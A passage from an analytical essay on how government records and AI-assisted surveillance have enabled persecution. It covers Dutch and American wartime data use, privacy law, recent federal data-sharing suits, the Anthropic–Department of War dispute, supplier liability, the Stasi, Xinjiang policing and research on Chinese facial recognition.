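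Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, studied Amsterdam in more detail, using a registration list of 77,238 Jews drawn up in about May 1941. He controlled for age, sex, class, religion, marriage and nationality. A typical Dutch-born woman in his comparison group had a 24.4 percent chance of surviving. Being born abroad raised this to 33.8 percent, and a foreign nationality raised it further. With both effects combined, the chance was about 38 percent for someone born in Germany who was still a German citizen. These chances differed even though everyone in the study had registered.

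Some of the foreigners' survival advantage could be an error in the data. If clerks misspelled foreign names more often, more foreign victims would fail to match the lists of the dead and would look like survivors. But at least part of the advantage is probably real, because when Tammes checked the apparent survivors against separate, incomplete lists of people alive after the war, Germans and Poles were overrepresented among those he found.

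There are other explanations. German Jews had already seen what the Nazis did, and may have hidden or fled sooner. In Amsterdam, many of them had worked for a refugee committee that became part of the Jewish Council, and they and their relatives received more of the exemptions that postponed deportation. German Jews also held positions in Westerbork that let them keep themselves and their families off the trains for longer.

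The lists leave out anyone who avoided registering, so Seltzer and Anderson could still be right about a few individuals. But those few cannot explain why thousands of refugees who had registered survived at a higher rate. To measure what registration did, historians would need to compare unregistered people with registered neighbors in the same town, and hardly anyone refused to register, so there are too few to compare.

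### What a writer on AI can take from the case

The Dutch case shows how quickly a government can turn ordinary records into a means of persecution. Methorst had promoted the personal cards as an aid to town halls and social research. Within three years, clerks were marking some of them with a "J". About nine months after the decree, Lentz's office had a nearly complete card index of the country's Jews. None of the municipalities Tammes studied sabotaged the work. A writer on AI can cite the case as a warning about data that a government collects for good reasons.

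It would be wrong to say that IBM's machines found the victims, or that the Nazis could not have found them without registers. The death rates of 73, 40 and 25 percent don't show how much difference better data made, because the three countries also differed in who governed them, how willing the police were to help and how many people had gone into hiding. Tammes's figures are too few and too mixed to show that registration made no difference, and most Dutch Jews were at the address on file when the summons or the police arrived.

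How much a new technology adds depends on what the persecutors can already do. Face recognition would have added little in Riga in July 1941, where local men could tell the killers whom to arrest. It might have added much more in the Netherlands, where at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding and about 16,000 of them survived there. The register did not show where they had gone. A system that recognized faces in the street, or flagged a couple buying food for four, might have found many of them. That is a reasonable inference from how people hid, but we can't confirm it from the history of the 1940s because the police had no comparable technology.

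## Whether legal limits on records hold when a government wants the data

No Dutch law could have kept the Germans away from the Dutch registers, because they had conquered the country and could ignore its parliament. The United States in December 1941 is a fairer test of Cantrill's remedy of enforcing existing laws. It still had working courts and free elections when its government wanted to know where people of Japanese ancestry lived.

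### How the army used the 1940 census

The 1940 census recorded each person's race, and "Japanese" was one of the categories. About 127,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived in the continental United States, most on the West Coast, and nearly two-thirds were citizens by birth. The law prohibited the Census Bureau from revealing any individual's answers.

Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on the Japanese American population. In January 1942 it gave the army counts by census tract, a neighborhood of a few thousand people. On 19 February, President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the removal of Japanese Americans. Later that month, as Seltzer and Anderson recount, the bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help with the evacuation. It also supplied maps showing how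 many Japanese Americans lived in each city block.

From late March 1942, the army removed Japanese Americans from the coast one district at a time, with 108 orders that each covered roughly a thousand people. Drawing districts of equal population requires counts for small areas, which the census block maps had. The army did not need names from the census, because it posted notices telling families to report to a local office, where they registered themselves, much as Dutch Jews had.

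Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed on 27 March 1942, let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to other parts of the government for use in the war. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no proof that the Census Bureau had given out names, but they later found it and published it in 2007. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for a list of the people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and within about a week the bureau sent the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people. This release doesn't show whether the bureau also gave out the names of people on the West Coast.

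### What was legal

Almost all of this was legal. The bureau could lawfully publish totals and lend out a statistician, and because the confidentiality rule covered only individuals, it could also give the army counts for tracts and blocks. By the time it released the 79 names, Congress had suspended the rule that would have forbidden it. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in *Korematsu v. United States* in December 1944 and did not repudiate that decision until 2018.

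J. C. Capt, the bureau's director, showed the clearest willingness to break the law. Even before the War Powers bill reached Congress, he said he would give the defense authorities a way to check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans. He could have been prosecuted if he had done so then, but nobody could have been charged under existing law for anything else in this episode.

Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that the Census Bureau broke the spirit, if not the letter, of its confidentiality promise by supplying block counts and expert help. The promise protected individual answers, but the army didn't need those to remove Japanese Americans from their homes.

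It is uncertain how much the census counts mattered. The FBI used its own lists to arrest more than a thousand Japanese community leaders within days of Pearl Harbor, and the army could have found the main Japanese neighborhoods by asking the local police. The removals would probably have gone ahead without the census, but with more delays and mistakes.

The same law protected records better in calmer times. The Census Bureau says it refused in 1947 to give the attorney general information about particular people for the FBI. The wartime provision lapsed that year.

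### Five kinds of safeguard

Seltzer and Anderson sort the possible protections into five kinds and claim only that each makes misuse more expensive.

The most drastic safeguard, called a substantive safeguard, is not to collect the dangerous information at all. Soon after the Second World War, the Dutch removed religion from their census and population register. But nobody can be sure which information will become dangerous. Killers have sometimes targeted city dwellers or people who could read. Leaving information out of the records also makes discrimination harder to prove.

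Methodological safeguards make the data less useful for finding people. A survey of one household in a hundred can't produce a list of every member of a minority. Statisticians can also swap some answers between records, so that no single record is reliable. These safeguards also make the data less accurate for honest users. When the Census Bureau added random errors to its 2020 counts to protect privacy, Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop it.

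Organizational safeguards divide up the data or the power to release it. One survey of sensitive subjects kept the answers in one file and the names in another, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, out of reach of domestic courts. Seltzer and Anderson also cite the decentralized Dutch population register as an example. But the register was decentralized during the war too, and the Germans told each municipality to send in its list, so separate custodians protect people only if some of them refuse such orders.

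Legal safeguards, such as the census confidentiality law, usually don't restrict the release of small-area counts. In an emergency, a legislature can suspend these safeguards, as Congress did in 1942, and officials can ignore them, as Census Director J.C. Capt was ready to do.

The last kind of safeguard is ethical. The International Statistical Institute, a professional body, has a declaration of ethics that statisticians can cite when the law does not support them. Such a code cannot restrain someone who thinks he is doing his duty. Capt and Dedrick were respected professionals who volunteered their help, and they also campaigned unsuccessfully for a national population register.

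These safeguards differ most in how long it takes to undo them. Congress suspended census confidentiality less than four months after Pearl Harbor. If the 1940 census had never asked about race, the government would have had to survey 130 million people again or infer race from surnames and places of birth. The safeguards that are hardest to reverse also have the greatest drawbacks in ordinary times, which is probably why governments rely so heavily on law.

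### Privacy laws in the United States and Germany

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data center that would bring together statistical records from different American agencies for research. At House subcommittee hearings the next year, supporters said they had no interest in individuals. Critics answered that to combine a person's tax and census records, the center would have to keep something that identified that person, so it could also assemble a file on anyone. The critics were right about that, and the proposal failed.

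But the agencies went on computerizing their own records and exchanging them. In 1973 a government advisory committee proposed rules for all such record systems. The rules would ban secret systems and give people a right to prevent information they provided for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The Watergate scandal, in which President Nixon's staff had tried to use the tax authorities against his enemies, gave Congress a reason to act, and it passed the Privacy Act in 1974 and a much stricter law on tax records in 1976.

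The Privacy Act lets people see and correct their federal records and bars agencies from disclosing those records without written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. The broadest exception lets an agency share a record for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the reason it collected the record, if it has published a notice describing that use. The agency therefore has a large say in what counts as routine. The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people an immigration service would want to find.

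It is also hard to win damages under the Act. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, hid his HIV infection from the aviation authorities but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he applied for disability benefits. The government discovered this by comparing the two agencies' records. The lower courts agreed that the government had broken the Privacy Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Cooper could not recover damages for mental distress, the only harm he claimed.

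West Germans had a stronger reason to distrust the census planned for spring 1983, because the government meant to let town halls use the answers to correct their population registers. After protests and calls for a boycott, the Federal Constitutional Court halted the count, and in December it struck down that part of the law. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what the state knows about them may stop going to meetings or joining associations, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people can in principle decide who uses facts about them.

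The court accepted most of the census, which went ahead in 1987. It also allowed parliament to limit the new right for an overriding public interest, provided that the law stated the purpose clearly. The ruling therefore protects people much less against uses of their data that parliament has chosen than against unauthorized ones. Still, a German parliament that wants to link records has to say so and defend it in court, and an ordinary majority cannot suspend the constitution as Congress suspended the census law.

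German police tested the ruling after September 2001, when they searched for hidden terrorists by combining records from universities, town halls and the register of foreigners. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone they gathered data on about five million people and filtered them for young men from Muslim countries. The search uncovered no terrorists. In 2006, more than four years after the search, the Constitutional Court enforced the limit, ruling that the police had needed evidence of a specific danger and that a tense world situation was not enough.

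### Linked federal databases since 2025

The Trump administration has linked federal records on a scale that critics in the 1960s feared, without building a national data center. Executive Order 14243, of March 2025, told agencies to share unclassified records with each other and remove rules that prevented sharing, as far as the law allowed. Immigration enforcement quickly became one of the main uses of the shared records. Courts have since ruled on tax, health and Social Security records, and the results depended heavily on which statute protected each type.

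Tax records had the strongest protection. The 1976 law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help with a criminal investigation, but the requesting agency must supply the person's name and address with its request. In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) request the addresses of people under investigation. ICE then submitted about 1.28 million names, and in August the IRS returned addresses for about 47,000 of them.

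Two lawsuits over the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer addresses with ICE had different results. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a judge refused to block the agreement, and in February 2026 the appeals court in Washington agreed that its terms were probably lawful. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, another judge examined what the IRS had done under the agreement. She suspended the sharing in November 2025, when ICE already had the addresses, and later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times by answering requests in which ICE had left out the person's address or supplied an obviously incomplete one. The address requirement keeps police from using tax records to locate people they can't find.

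Health records had less protection. In the summer of 2025, Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, gave immigration officials data on millions of patients, and a group of states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of those states' data because the agencies had changed a long-standing policy without explaining why. In December, he let them share basic facts, including addresses and immigration status, but continued to protect medical details. He found that immigration law clearly allowed this sharing. One provision, from 1952, entitles immigration officials to any information other departments have about the identity and location of noncitizens.

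That ruling weakens the case for relying on existing law, which allowed the disclosure as long as the agencies properly explained their reasons. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a user guide for an ICE program built by the company Palantir. The program maps possible targets for deportation and scores how reliable each address is. According to the guide, some of the addresses came from the health department. An officer can use the map to choose a neighborhood, as the army did with its block maps, and then open a file on each person in it.

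The Social Security case shows how much a court depends on what the government tells it. A judge in Maryland found that the Social Security Administration had probably violated the Privacy Act by giving access to its files to the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case continued. In January 2026 the government told the Maryland court that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. Members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and one had signed an agreement with a political group that was looking for evidence of voter fraud. The agency said it had no evidence that the group received the data.

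Most of these were early rulings, before any trial. They show that legal limits still have some effect, because officials had to give reasons and a judge stopped one transfer. The limits worked best where Congress had written a narrow rule for one kind of record in response to a particular abuse. They were weaker where officials could cite a broad exception, and in the tax case they worked only after officials had handed over tens of thousands of addresses.

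### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company can also set its own limits on how a government uses its product. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on barring lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

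Anthropic and the department disagreed about whether existing law limits surveillance enough. Anthropic thought AI had made things possible that the law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not cover them. The department thought a supplier should not add limits to those in the law. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

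Anthropic was right that there is a gap in the legal limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in a memo that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant to do so. Its staff had searched the American part of the data only five times in two and a half years. An AI system could examine all of it every day, which would presumably be lawful under the agency's reading of the law.

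On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of military systems as a security threat, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed within days.

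Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely in its favor. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had done so without first giving the company a hearing. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

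The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute it applied does not require bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do a lawful task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had stretched the statute's word "manipulate" too far, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that favors the department.

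The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed panel decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

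But both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether it may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department could still buy from someone else. Hegseth told the company in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

The contract was also a fairly weak protection while it lasted. Judge Lin found that the ban on surveillance was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some requests, which worried the appeals court, but the company had no way to check whether the department was following the contract.

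The department has a serious case too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Another argument is that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomes the California ruling but also objects that Americans' privacy depends on the decisions of private companies, and it blames Congress for not passing laws against such surveillance. A statute is probably the best answer to both sides because it would bind the department and every supplier, although the events of 1942 are a reason not to assume that it would survive a war.

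### Suits against suppliers

Cantrill would hold suppliers responsible for abuses they knowingly assist. The wartime inquiry into IBM came to nothing because the government needed IBM's machines. But victims can sometimes sue when a government will not prosecute. For decades, their main hope in American courts was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue over serious violations of international law.

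Black South Africans sued IBM under the US Alien Tort Statute in litigation that began in 2002. They alleged that the company had helped to run the identity system behind apartheid's racial classification. They also alleged that it had helped to produce identity documents for Bophuthatswana, one of the "homelands" to which the government assigned Black people in order to strip them of their South African citizenship. In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York dismissed what remained of the case. The judges accepted that IBM's alleged design work in the United States gave an American court a reason to hear the claim. But they required the plaintiffs to show that IBM had acted with the purpose of helping to take away people's citizenship, not just that it knew what the documents were for. The court found that the allegations suggested no motive beyond making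 money.

Almost every supplier would pass that test. A company that sells a database to the police wants to be paid, and usually has no opinion about whom they arrest. Cantrill blames IBM for putting profit above everything else, but under this test that same motive was IBM's best defense.

The case against Cisco Systems looked stronger because the plaintiffs alleged that the company had customized its technology for the abuse. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued in 2011. According to Partners in Justice (2026), they alleged that Cisco did this to help China track them, knowing that torture would follow. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived parts of it in 2023.

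On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the lawsuit against Cisco by six votes to three. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the 1789 statute, a possibility the Court had left open in 2004. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the Court held this law does not cover people who merely aid and abet torture.

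The Court ruled only that the plaintiffs could not bring the claim, so after fifteen years no trial had determined whether Cisco did what they alleged. Foreigners who sued an American AI company under these statutes for helping their government persecute them would face the same obstacle, even if they had emails proving that the company knew.

Congress could also give victims a right to sue, and the government already restricts exports to some surveillance companies at its own discretion. French law has gone further. In 2021, nearly ten years after Muammar Gaddafi's death, investigating judges in Paris charged the company Amesys with complicity in torture for selling his government in Libya a system for monitoring the internet, which his police had allegedly used to find dissidents.

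## Whether repression still needs many willing people

A system like the one Amesys sold could show Gaddafi's police who was criticizing him, but officers still had to arrest the critics. Amodei, Davidson and others expect AI to take over much of that work too, so that a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse. They assume that past dictatorships needed many people to watch and punish the population, and that the difficulty of finding such people limited what those dictatorships could do. East Germany is a good test of both assumptions because the Stasi's records show how many people it used.

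### How many people worked for the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that took over its files. East Germany had about 16 million people, so about one in 57 was a Stasi employee or informer.

Some writers give much higher figures for informers. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) cites accounts of between 500,000 and two million. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who found 189,000 informers in 1989 and about 620,000 over East Germany's whole existence. An earlier estimate for 1989 was 174,000. Dividing the 620,000 by the 1989 population makes informers seem more than three times as common as they were that year. The two million figure is a former Stasi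 colonel's guess, and it includes people who passed on information only occasionally.

Even the lower count includes people who did little spying. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, distinguish informers who gathered information from those who provided logistics, such as a flat for secret meetings, and from openly loyal citizens who usually did not spy. In the 1980s, East Germany's counties averaged 3.8 informers who gathered information per thousand residents.

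A dictatorship can manage with a small secret police. The Gestapo had only about 7,000 employees in 1937, in a country of more than 65 million people. It was able to stay that small partly because ordinary Germans volunteered information. The historian Robert Gellately studied the Gestapo's Würzburg files on forbidden relationships between Jews and non-Jews and found that more than half of the cases began with a tip from the public.

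The Stasi had no shortage of willing informers either. According to Lichter and colleagues, its officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. Some recruits believed in socialism and others wanted help with their careers, while the Stasi rarely forced anyone. So the first assumption is partly right, since the Stasi used a great many people, but the second is doubtful for informers. Replacing them with AI would have saved the regime money and secret meetings, but it wouldn't have removed much of a limit on its power.

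### Four kinds of work

The Stasi collected information, read it, judged who was an enemy, and enforced its decisions. AI can do some of these tasks much better than others.

The Stasi collected information by opening mail, tapping telephones, breaking into flats and listening to its informers. Phones and cameras now collect much of the same kind of information, often without any AI. But an informer could report what a friend said at the kitchen table. A government can get that electronically only if there is a working microphone in the room, so dissidents who know this leave their phones at home.

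Of the tasks involved in repression, AI has most changed the reading of what surveillance collects. Lichter and colleagues mention two million bugged telephone conversations. If each lasted ten minutes, one person would need about 167 working years to listen to them all. A hundred modern graphics chips could probably transcribe them within a few days. A language model could then summarize each one and pick out those that mention a planned protest, though it would make mistakes, as human listeners did.

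Chinese officials seem interested in such uses. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request does not show that anyone built the system.

Judging is harder to automate. A program can give each person a score, but an official has to decide what counts as disloyalty and what score should lead to punishment. The Stasi also had to decide what to do about each person. Instead of arresting people, it often kept them out of university, blocked their promotions, or spread half-true stories that ruined their friendships and careers. A language model could write such stories about thousands of people and send them to their colleagues.

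Software can also enforce some decisions. During the Covid pandemic, Chinese cities used a phone app that showed a green, yellow or red code, and people with red codes could not travel or enter public places. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how customers of several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in 2022 because they could not withdraw their money. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from traveling. A handful of officials could thus stop a demonstration without sending police to it. But somebody still had to check the codes at stations and shops, and only force can stop a crowd that ignores them. People are also still needed to make arrests and guard prisoners.

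### What the informers left behind

If machines replaced informers, they might also do a different kind of damage. Lichter and colleagues measured how a dense network of informers affected East Germans after the regime fell. They could not simply compare heavily and lightly watched counties, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different. In the raw figures, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting.

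Lichter and colleagues got around this problem by relying on how the Stasi was organized. East Germany ran nearly everything from Berlin, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited many more informers than others. The researchers compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They then used only the part of the difference in informers that they could predict from the average in the rest of each district, so that a county's own peculiarities would matter less. They took the outcomes from a large household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, which let them assign people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

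An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, or about 1.4 more per thousand residents, reduced trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation and made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. It also lowered the monthly income of people in work by about 84 euros and the share who became self-employed by 1.6 percentage points. Political interest was already lower in the first years after reunification, but the effect on incomes appeared only in the mid-1990s. This order fits the idea that distrust came before lower incomes.

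The design depends on there being no other important differences between districts at their borders. That is plausible, because the districts had no power to make laws and the paired counties had looked alike in the 1920s and 1930s. But the comparison covered only 14 districts, and the result for self-employment is no longer clearly significant under stricter tests. The study's most striking claim is that the Stasi could explain up to half of the income gap between East and West Germany. Lichter and colleagues present this as a rough calculation, and it extends the effect of small differences between neighboring counties to a country that had no Stasi.

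They also doubt that electronic surveillance would have the same effect. An East German had reason to suspect his friends, while someone whose phone the government monitors has more reason to distrust the phone company and the state. A government that replaced informers with software might therefore do less harm to friendships. It could also find surveillance politically easier to sustain, since people wouldn't have to wonder which neighbor had informed on them.

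### Why the files did not save the regime

The Stasi knew its opponents well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and most of them can't have been on a list of known opponents. They were ordinary residents who came out because others had, or because Hungary had opened its border in September and thousands of East Germans were leaving.

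Information about these people would not have helped much anyway. Soviet tanks had saved the regime from an uprising in 1953, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in Leipzig on 9 October, though some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Local commanders received no clear order from Berlin to attack, and they let the march go ahead, a month before the Wall opened.

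The Stasi then collapsed without a fight. It had 91,000 employees but could not protect its own buildings once the government had lost its nerve. BStU records that civil rights activists occupied its Erfurt office on 4 December 1989 and that crowds stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. In the meantime, officers had been destroying files, with most success in the department for foreign espionage.

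These events partly support the view that AI would remove a limit on repression. Machines would not have stayed home as the absent militiamen did, and a leader with an army of machines would not have needed Gorbachev's troops. But the order to attack never came, and obedient machines, like the soldiers, would not have attacked without it. In 1989 leaders lacked the will to use force and some subordinates were unwilling to obey, and AI would directly replace only the subordinates' willingness.

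### Policing by app in Xinjiang

The Chinese region of Xinjiang has the best-documented system of police surveillance that combines large amounts of data with automatic alerts. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published "China's Algorithms of Repression", a study of the phone app that police there used to connect to a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The researchers obtained a copy of the app and reverse-engineered it with a security company's help to learn which tasks it assigned to officers.

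The process worked like this:

1. Checkpoints, cameras and phone inspections supplied data on where people went and what software they used. Officials visiting homes added details such as blood type, religious practice and the reading on the electricity meter.
2. The platform looked for behavior that the authorities considered suspicious, such as using too much electricity or a phone registered to somebody else. Avoiding the front door could also make a person suspect. Many of the rules were simple ones that needed no advanced AI.
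3. It sent an alert to a nearby officer, who had to investigate by telephone or in person and enter the results in the app.
4. Officials decided whether to leave the person alone, continue watching or send them to a detention camp.

Most of these steps needed people. In late 2017 the authorities said they were sending more than a million officials to stay with families in Xinjiang, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that the region advertised in the year to July 2017, or about four for every thousand residents. That is not far below the Stasi's full-time staff relative to population, though some of the jobs may not have been filled and many were for low-paid assistants. The number of people doing the work therefore increased greatly, at least in the platform's first years.

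The platform sorted people faster than the Stasi could have. According to a leaked police bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706 more. Officers could not have looked carefully at most of these cases.

The app also let supervisors monitor the officers by assigning them tasks and scoring how well each official completed them. In earlier systems, a reluctant policeman could claim he had visited an address and found nobody home. That is much riskier when an app records where he was, when, and what he entered. Software can therefore make a ruler less dependent on *willing* people long before it reduces the number of people he needs.

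This evidence is from 2017 to 2019, before language models could read messages and reports in bulk. The same system might need fewer clerks today, but it would still need people to run the checkpoints and guard the camps.

### Facial recognition and protest in the rest of China

Economists have tried to measure whether such technology works. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from companies that make facial recognition systems. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

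When unrest in a prefecture (a unit somewhat larger than a typical city) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next three months. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest began, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases prevented later protests. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which police departments can't control. Some weather conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people are also protesting elsewhere in China. If facial recognition works, those conditions should lead to less unrest in prefectures that have already bought a lot of it than in prefectures that have bought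 less.

An additional standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and combining facial recognition with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run cities.

The study also has the best evidence on labor. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs. We would expect this if cameras replaced officers on patrol but someone in an office still had to check the alerts. But the figures cover only new hires, so they do not show that the police force shrank. In Xinjiang, the authorities had hired enormous numbers of people. Whether AI saves labor seems to depend on whether a government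 wants the same amount of control for less money or much more control.

Cities chose how much AI to buy, unlike the weather, and a city that bought a lot could have tightened other controls at the same time. Beraja and colleagues accounted for several of these, including past police hiring, and the result hardly changed. The data also cannot show how the systems prevented unrest, which matters for whether repression still needs many willing people. Police still needed officers if they used the systems to find and detain organizers, but a few technicians may have been enough if people stayed home because they had seen the cameras. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China owes its stability primarily to AI.

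They also found that within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a troubled area, a company had produced nearly 50% more software products, including more for ordinary commercial customers. The police thus helped pay for the next generation of the technology.

### Whether digital dictatorships last longer

Fewer protests do not necessarily mean a longer-lived regime, but the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found a link between digital repression and survival. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and those that survived had used more digital repression on average. They also calculated that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but nearly 25 years since then. They argued in Foreign Affairs that digital tools let a regime watch more people with far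 fewer resources, because "no one has to pay a software program" to read messages.

We can't tell from this correlation how much the technology contributed. Rich governments with strong ruling parties can afford better surveillance and would probably outlast others even without it. A regime that expects to fall within two years has little reason to start a camera network that takes five years to build. The average lifespan of regimes may also have risen because the end of the Cold War made short-lived military governments rarer. And digital repression in these years largely meant censoring websites and shutting down the internet, so we can infer little about AI from the comparison.

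East Germany shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Its regime fell in 1989 despite having an exceptionally large secret police. A researcher who ranked dictatorships by surveillance a year earlier could easily have concluded that surveillance had kept the regime in power for 39 years. The weather study is better evidence that the technology has an effect, though it measures unrest in Chinese prefectures, not whether a regime survives.

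### Whether prediction fails rulers

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that AI's power to find unknown opponents is largely an illusion. They accept that it can recognize someone whose face is already on file, filter messages with predictable words and sort leads for human officers. But a ruler looking for future rebels in the whole population has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. The police will punish and anger many loyal citizens if the threshold is low, and miss real opponents if it is high.

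Because rebels are rare, even an accurate program will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a program scans a million people, ten of whom are planning a revolt, and is right 99 percent of the time about both rebels and loyal citizens. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged will be a rebel. Checking every case will overwhelm officers, but if they don't check, the police will arrest thousands of innocent people.

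Greater accuracy would sharply reduce the number of false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A program that wrongly flagged only one loyal citizen in ten thousand would flag 100 of them instead of 10,000. A language model might also review the first program's alerts by reading each person's messages, which would ease the shortage of human reviewers. But the two programs might make the same mistakes, in which case the second check would help much less.

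Skeptics have better reasons to doubt that a program could predict rebellion so accurately. People who know which words and journeys attract attention avoid them, so last year's data become a poor guide. The program is also trained on reports from local officials, who hide unrest when Beijing rewards calm and exaggerate threats when it rewards vigilance. And a government can't easily test the predictions, since it never finds out whether someone it detained would have rebelled.

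How much the errors hurt a ruler depends on who suffers from them. China's Covid controls fell on nearly everyone, including the majority in its largest cities. After nationwide protests in November 2022, the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks, though it also detained some of the protesters. In Xinjiang, officials sent nearly two-thirds of the people flagged in that week of June 2017 to camps and showed little concern about how many were harmless. The victims were from a minority that could not punish the government for its mistakes. The dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe therefore protects a majority much better than a small group that the majority is willing to see persecuted.

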